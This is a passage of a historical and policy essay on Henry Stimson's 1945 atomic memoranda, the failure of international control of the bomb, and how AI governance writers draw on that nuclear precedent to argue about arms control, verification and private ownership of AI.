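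Stimson expected the Soviets to respond to an Anglo-American monopoly with "a secret armament race of a rather desperate character", which he thought might already have begun. He cared less about when the Soviets built a bomb than about whether they would then be willing partners. If the Americans went on negotiating with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip", Soviet distrust would grow. He conceded that he was gambling on Soviet good faith and that Moscow might get the bomb somewhat sooner as a result, but he judged the risk of increasing Soviet distrust to be greater.

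Stimson wanted Truman to go directly to Moscow, after talking to the British. The United States would offer to stop improving and making bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same. It might also impound the bombs it had if all three agreed never to use one without the consent of the other two. The three governments could also share the commercial and humanitarian benefits of atomic energy. France and China would join later, and the agreement would eventually become part of the United Nations. Stimson considered this order the most important part of the plan, because he believed that the Soviets would not take seriously a proposal that came from many small nations after "loose debates".

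Stimson returned to his April theme of technical power outrunning moral power, but he no longer mentioned inspection. He relied instead on trust, which he called the only way to make a man trustworthy. He may have meant inspection to come later in the negotiations, but the paper gives no way to tell whether the Soviets had stopped work.

Byrnes had tried to prevent any such proposal. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945) record him recalling in October that he had "begged" Stimson not to recommend that the president's message discuss international consultation. He felt closest to Groves's views and thought the government did not yet know enough to discuss cooperation.

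Truman seemed sympathetic when Stimson took him through the paper on 12 September, and he devoted the cabinet meeting of 21 September, Stimson's 78th birthday and last day in office, to the subject. Dean Acheson, standing in for Byrnes at the State Department, supported a direct approach, as did Henry Wallace, now Secretary of Commerce. James Forrestal, the Secretary of the Navy, led the opposition and argued that the bomb belonged to the American people. Much of the argument was about giving away the secret of the bomb, which Stimson had not proposed. Newspapers soon reported a plan by Wallace to give the secret to Russia. Truman asked for written opinions, and on 3 October he told Congress that he would talk first to Britain and Canada, and then to other nations.

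Stimson's approach probably would not have stopped the race. Stalin had set up a special committee to build a Soviet bomb on 20 August, three weeks before Stimson signed his paper. Bohr had urged making an offer before Hiroshima, which would at least have come before that order. But Soviet spies had been reporting on the project for years, and Stalin already had a small programme.

In November Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers called for a United Nations commission on atomic energy, the international route Stimson had warned against. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the commission on 14 June 1946. Under the Baruch Plan an international authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could lead to a weapon, and would inspect all the rest. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation, and the United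 States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted bombs banned and existing ones destroyed first, and would not give up the veto. On 30 December 1946 the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The attempt at international control had nevertheless failed, because the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent.

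### Why Stimson published the April text

The public first read the April memorandum a few weeks later, in Stimson's article for the February 1947 issue of *Harper's*. Criticism of the bombings had grown since the previous summer, when the *New Yorker* published John Hersey's account of six survivors of Hiroshima. The criticism alarmed Conant, who urged Stimson to reply. McGeorge Bundy, the son of Stimson's wartime assistant Harvey Bundy, drafted much of the article.

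Stimson's main argument was that the shock of the bomb ended the war and saved many more lives than it took. He wrote that he had been told an invasion might cause over a million American casualties, a figure historians have disputed ever since. He introduced the April memorandum as "a fair sample of the state of our thinking at the time", and it helped his case by showing that the men who recommended the bombing had understood what they were dealing with.

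Stimson's published text of the memorandum can be checked against the surviving original and is reliable apart from the cut in paragraph 4. The account he wrote around it calls for more caution. He moved directly from paragraph 9 to the Interim Committee and its recommendations on Japan, implying that the bombing followed from the memorandum's warning, but paragraph 9 gave the committee no part in that decision. He also left out the "royal straight flush", the "master card" and the bargain over eastern Europe. Like the cut, these omissions obscure the Soviet Union's role. He wrote that the committee "carefully considered" a detailed warning or a demonstration, but on 31 May its discussion of a demonstration began over lunch and ended that afternoon, although it returned to the subject in June, after the panel's report.

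### Whether the April warning changed any decision

Gar Alperovitz has argued since the 1960s that American leaders had other ways to end the war and that concern with the Soviet Union mattered most in their decision to use the bomb. On his reading, the April memorandum may well have influenced policy, but through paragraph 7, on foreign relations, rather than the warning in paragraph 5. The May diary entries are among his best evidence. He also cites the diary of Joseph Davies, a former ambassador to Moscow. Truman told Davies on 21 May that he wanted to delay meeting Stalin until after the first test. Burr notes that Robert Maddox and Gabriel Kolko deny that Truman timed the conference to intimidate the Soviets. The delay itself is hard to dispute, since Stimson recorded Truman telling him much the same on 6 June. But Truman's wish to know whether the bomb worked before the meeting does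 not show that he used it on a city to frighten Stalin.

Barton Bernstein accepts that officials hoped for diplomatic gains, but he thinks Truman would have used the bomb even without that hope, because he had inherited the assumption that it would be used. Oppenheimer's 1954 recollection, quoted in a U.S. Army history, supports this view: "we always assumed" that if the bombs were needed, "they would be used". If Bernstein is right, the warning could not have affected the bombing, because nobody was deciding whether to bomb.

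Martin Sherwin noted that the Franck group and Truman's advisers both expected an atomic attack on Japan to shock the Soviets. The Franck group thought the shock would start an arms race, while the advisers hoped it would make Moscow easier to deal with. This leaves open the possibility that fear of the bomb's future became a reason to use it. Some of the scientists whose views the panel reported did reason this way. The evidence that Stimson did is weaker, because his own written defence of the bombing rests on ending the war.

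Malloy rejects the idea that there was a single decision to use the bomb. He finds no evidence that any senior American official considered whether to use it, though the many smaller decisions about where, when and how are well documented. His claim is a little too strong, given Roosevelt's question to Bush in September 1944. Stimson could affect the smaller decisions, and he saved Kyoto because of its place in Japanese culture and his concern for America's standing after the war. On 24 July he also told Truman that destroying the city might turn the Japanese towards Russia. Malloy thinks Stimson lost a larger opportunity on 29 May, when he and Marshall put off a decision on softer surrender terms. Stimson called it "an awkward meeting" because some of those present were not allowed to know about the bomb. He expected to return to the terms when the bomb was nearly ready, but by then the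 military plans were much harder to change.

If Wellerstein is right that Truman sincerely thought the target was military, neither the April briefing nor anything Stimson told him afterwards had made clear what the bomb would do to a city. The notes to Wellerstein's recent book, *The Most Awful Responsibility*, also cite a telegram of 24 July that could have left Truman thinking only one bomb would be ready in early August. On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Marshall wrote on a memorandum from Groves that nobody was to drop the next bomb "without express authority from the President". That afternoon Truman told his cabinet that he had ordered a halt. According to Wallace's diary, Truman said the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible, and that he did not like killing "all those kids". This was the clearest restraint Truman placed on the bomb during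 the war, and the reason he gave for it does not appear in Stimson's memorandum.

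## How writers on AI governance use the precedent

It is hard to find a work on AI governance that quotes the April memorandum. Writers on AI who mention Stimson usually cite his September 1945 proposal for a direct agreement with the Soviet Union. Others draw on the early atomic period without naming him.

### September rather than April

Henry Kissinger, the former US Secretary of State, and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison write in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (*Foreign Affairs*, October 2023) that Stimson proposed sharing the American monopoly with Stalin and Churchill in a great-power "condominium" that would stop the bomb from spreading. They do not name a document. The description only loosely fits the September memorandum, because Churchill had lost office in July and Stimson had not offered to share the bombs themselves.

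Kissinger and Allison add that Truman set up a committee under Dean Acheson to pursue Stimson's proposal. According to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), James Byrnes authorised that committee in January 1946. Its work led to the American plan at the United Nations, not to the direct approach Stimson wanted.

Allison returned to the subject in 2024 in *The National Insecurity of AI*, written after a workshop on AI and national security. He calls Stimson "one of the toughest and savviest statesmen in American history", but notes that he wanted to share the atomic monopoly with Stalin. (He also says, wrongly, that Stimson was Secretary of War during the First World War. Stimson's first term ended in 1913.) Allison groups him with Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell, who called on governments in 1955 to abolish war. He argues that the bomb bewildered even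 hard-headed people, and that those now thinking about AI are no more confused than they were.

Allison does not recommend Stimson's answer for AI. He and Kissinger had argued that calls for a pause, a ban or a world regulator repeat nuclear-era proposals that failed, because each would require leading states to give up sovereignty. But the plan that failed was Baruch's, and governments never tried Stimson's direct approach. Kissinger and Allison's advice looks rather like Stimson's. They wanted the American and Chinese presidents to talk privately first, the countries with advanced AI to negotiate formally next, and a wider framework to follow. The main difference is that the United States had a monopoly to bargain with in Stimson's time, while Kissinger and Allison counted two AI superpowers.

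In 2023 Kissinger and Allison wrote that the differences between AI and nuclear weapons were "at least as significant as the similarities". A year later Allison judged the differences "more salient", chiefly because private companies develop AI and it is advancing so fast.

*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), by the philosopher Toby Ord, covers the years in which Stimson supervised the project but never mentions him. It describes the Interim Committee without naming its chairman, and its sixteen-entry list of the most influential people omits Stimson. Ord's main lesson for AI comes from Soviet espionage. He estimates that key ideas leaked between two months and two years after each breakthrough. A laboratory that put off safety research until its AI was nearly as capable as a person would therefore have almost no lead left for it. Ord compares the history to "another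 traveller's journey in a nearby land" and warns against fitting expectations too closely to one case.

### Radical plans and fragile support

Zaidi and Dafoe make fuller use of Stimson. They trace his changing terms for cooperation with Moscow from December 1944, through June and July 1945, to September, but leave the April memorandum out of that account. They ask how a proposal that would normally seem naive can become official policy. They think it helps if the technology is spectacularly disruptive and if people feel that ordinary politics has failed.

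Their best example is the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, which Acheson's committee produced with consultants led by Oppenheimer. It proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own every uranium mine, refinery and plant for making bomb material, and do its own weapons research. No government proposed anything as intrusive for other arms in the 1940s.

The support did not last. By mid-1947 Oppenheimer was asking the American delegate to withdraw from the talks. Other supporters had been doubtful from the start. Groves told Congress in January 1946 that the country needed either a "hard-boiled, realistic enforceable world agreement" or, with its allies, exclusive supremacy. Zaidi and Dafoe think that such sceptics can be crucial to getting a plan adopted but may back it cynically. They point out that the Baruch Plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, so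 the United States would have learned a great deal before giving up much, and could then have abandoned the process. They describe this as a hidden American veto.

They also suggest that Stimson's approaching retirement helped convert him, since he could leave a legacy at little personal risk. They advise advocates of idealistic policies to look for officials about to leave office. The evidence for this is thin. Their other example is Byrnes, who they say set up Acheson's committee as one of his final acts, but he remained Secretary of State until January 1947. Stimson had been pressing presidents about control since March 1945, months before he left. His departure also hurt the proposal, because he was not there to defend it after the cabinet debate.

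Zaidi and Dafoe list many ways in which AI differs from the atomic case.

| | Atomic energy, 1943–1951 | AI, as Zaidi and Dafoe saw it in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Governments | Mainly private companies |
| Secrecy | Close, though the basic science was known | Knowledge more public and international |
| Use | A few sites, unclear economic value | Worldwide, with lower barriers to entry |
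| Danger | Easy to understand | Accident risks subtle or fantastic-seeming |
| Safety | Bombs and reactors do not adapt | Complex adaptive systems, probably harder to manage |
| Verification | Tests and missile deployments easier to detect | Harder, and the supply chain harder to control |
| Strategic value | Levels off once a state can retaliate after an attack | No obvious plateau |
| Political setting | The end of a catastrophic war | No such war |
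| Demonstration | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Visible harm may not come before attempts at control |
| Great powers | Recent allies with incompatible systems | Less directly opposed |
| Mutual knowledge | Little | More |

AI has the advantage in the last two rows, since rivals who know more about each other should find it easier to agree. However, the judgement that today's great powers are less opposed is less convincing now than when it was made. Allison expects AI to be at the centre of the fiercest rivalry in history. The row on verification also makes the atomic case look easier than it was, because nobody in 1945 had satellites to watch for missile sites.

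Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this history is a single case. One large shock to the decision-makers might have changed the outcome, so they advise against treating the failure of international control as the main evidence. They prefer to study how officials took in information, formed beliefs and chose strategies. They also admit that historians know much less about the Soviet side.

### What a review of 43 works found

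In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviews 43 English-language works that draw on nuclear history or strategy to learn about governing AI. She selected them by searching academic databases and the open web, then following up references in the works she found. She sorts them by the problem they address: the early development of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. She does not name Stimson in the body of the review.

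Her central finding is that the analogy can be useful even where the technologies differ, and she describes three of its functions. One is to supply concepts. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction, the Cold War form of deterrence. In their version, the threat of attacks on AI infrastructure deters any state from trying to dominate the others with superintelligence (AI that surpasses human intelligence).

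Writers also draw warnings from nuclear history. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from the Baruch Plan that rivals will not think a scheme fair if it locks in one country's lead. A third use of the precedent is to widen the range of policies that people will discuss. Emery-Xu and colleagues revived the Acheson-Lilienthal idea of international control, which is harder to dismiss as fantasy because American officials once took it seriously.

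Hatz's review excluded works that did not engage enough with a nuclear case or theory, and works that made no recommendation about AI. Few works by people who thought the analogy worthless would have qualified. The review is therefore good evidence of how people use the comparison but weaker evidence of how often it misleads them.

Hatz also noticed that early studies focused on the 1940s, while recent ones more often draw on later treaties and regulators. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, by the historian Niall Ferguson (2026), fits this pattern. Ferguson argues for a détente between the United States and China based on AI arms control, and takes his nuclear parallels from the late 1950s and early 1960s, when both superpowers had the bomb. Those years suit a contest between two leading powers better than April 1945 does.

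Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, goes further than arms control and argues that every government should be able to agree to prohibit superintelligence, because no state has an interest in a technology that nobody can control (Browne 2026). Kissinger and Allison had observed that no great power has ever forgone a technology it feared a rival would use against it. But if Browne is right that no country could control superintelligence the way it controls a bomb, the first to build it would not gain a weapon, and the nuclear record is a poor guide to whether governments could agree on a ban. A government that believes it can keep control would still have an incentive to race.

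### Official warnings about AI

In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models. Stimson's warning went further, but he wrote it in secret for Truman alone. The Bletchley signatories publicly committed to cooperate on safety, though they created no inspection rights and set no limits on development.

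In July 2026 Yvette Cooper, then the British foreign secretary, used *Britain's place in the new world order* (Cooper, 2026) to call for international agreement on AI safety. She argued that countries had agreed on nuclear rules only after Hiroshima and could not wait for "an AI equivalent of Hiroshima" (quoted in *UK foreign secretary warns world cannot wait for AI Hiroshima*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). The rules did come after Hiroshima, but the bombing was far from enough to produce them. The first attempt at control failed within seventeen months, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not open for signature until 1968. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, as reported by Hatz, the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading.

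On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI might outpace human control. He cited the government's AI Security Institute, which thinks this could happen on the current course but is not certain. According to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), he wants the G20 to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI at a summit in November 2027. Stimson's April 1945 memorandum attached no such date or forum to its warning.

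Burnham has much less to offer other governments than Stimson did. Stimson served the only country that could build the bomb, so he could propose that it hold back. Britain does not control the leading AI companies, most of which are American. President Trump, who could pressure them, wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

### Agreement among experts

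By April 1945 the Manhattan Project's scientists broadly agreed that the bomb would work, and Groves could give Truman a timetable. AI experts agree on much less. After a week of discussion with officials and business leaders, Allison was convinced that nobody knows how likely the worst outcomes are or what to do about them. Several authors in Hatz's review regard this lack of consensus as an obstacle to copying nuclear institutions.

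The reply is that April 1945 came late in the bomb's development. Ord notes that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed power from the atom as "moonshine" in 1933. When scientists learned of fission in 1939, Enrico Fermi thought it was conservative to play down the chance of a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, the physicist who had first thought of a chain reaction, believed it was conservative to assume that one would happen and take precautions. Ord heard people at a 2015 conference on AI safety use "conservative" in the same two ways. Even the 1941 British report that helped persuade Washington put the cost of a uranium plant at less than a fortieth of what the Americans eventually spent.

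Disagreement about AI therefore doesn't rule out serious danger, though it isn't evidence of it either. It does suggest that the present situation is closer to Szilard's in 1939 than to Stimson's in 1945. A government that waits for the kind of agreement Stimson had may not get it until the technology is nearly finished.

### Private ownership

Companies such as DuPont built and ran much of the Manhattan Project, but the government paid for it and owned the results. AI companies decide for themselves which models to train and what to disclose. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) warns that the leading laboratories can change global security faster than governments and international organisations can write rules. Allison called nationalising the laboratories "sheer fantasy" in the United States, at least without a major catastrophe.

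Governments can regulate companies they do not own, and nuclear power is an example. Ferguson notes that after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor, every American nuclear utility joined the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects its members' plants. He thinks such schemes need the backing of a regulator, insurers or the courts.

This answers the objection better for domestic safety than for international agreements. The US government controlled every plant that made atomic bombs, so Stimson could suggest that the country stop making them. A president who offered China a halt in AI development would first need the power to stop American companies, and China would need reason to believe he had used it.

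### Inspection

Kissinger and Allison stress that nuclear weapons are physical objects that inspectors can count, while much of the work on AI is conceptual and the use of AI is hard to observe. Hatz describes a partial answer, in which governments could track advanced chips much as they track uranium, because training the most capable models takes large numbers of these chips and their supply chain is concentrated. Mauricio Baker, whose work Hatz reviews, argues that tracking chips could make verification about as manageable as it was for nuclear arms, provided governments develop the methods in advance.

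But chips give off no radiation that could reveal a hidden site. Unlike uranium, a finished model can also be copied. Thieves who copy its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can run it elsewhere.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report relied in part on supplying countries with "denatured" nuclear fuel, which people at the time believed could not be used in weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe note that denaturing fuel in this way is not technically possible. If governments had adopted the plan, they would have relied on a safeguard that did not work. An AI treaty that depended on an untested safeguard built into chips would run a similar risk.

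### A visible demonstration of harm

International control became a public cause only after Hiroshima. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that governments will restrain AI based on forecasts alone. AI has so far done far less damage than the bomb did. In one serious incident, disclosed by Burnham, AI tools helped unknown attackers cripple services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions.

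A demonstration can also make control harder. Ord points out that one of the Manhattan Project's most valuable secrets was that a bomb was feasible. Before Hiroshima, a government that tried to build one risked spending a fortune for nothing. The bombing removed that doubt, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme at once. A spectacular AI disaster might likewise persuade some governments to accept limits but convince others that they must have the technology.

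### Warnings that look wise in hindsight

People remember Stimson's warning partly because so much of it came true, and Szilard's reputation poses the same problem of hindsight. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced Katja Grace's study of whether he foresaw nuclear weapons years ahead and succeeded in reducing the danger. MIRI campaigns on the risks of advanced AI and might have welcomed a heroic story, but according to Hatz, Grace found limited or ambiguous success at best.

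A fair test would count false alarms, and the Manhattan Project produced several. Ord recounts that in 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere, which further calculations ruled out. In 1943 scientists feared that Germany might poison Allied food supplies with radioactive material. Many of them had joined the project because they feared a German atomic bomb, but Germany never came close to building one. Even earlier, people had made almost the same claim about aircraft that Stimson made about the bomb. The title of Zaidi's 2011 article on plans for international control of flying comes from one such claim, that aviation "will either destroy or save our civilization".

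Some warnings deserve attention even though others have been false alarms. Ord distinguishes between judging a decision by what people knew at the time and judging it by its outcome, and he considers the race against Germany reasonable given what was known. Teller's alarm was also worth checking, because the calculations took little effort and an error could have killed everyone. Stimson's prediction that the monopoly would end was also well founded when he made it, because he could point to what foreign scientists already knew. A warning about AI needs similar evidence about AI itself, which Stimson's success in predicting the spread of the bomb does not provide.
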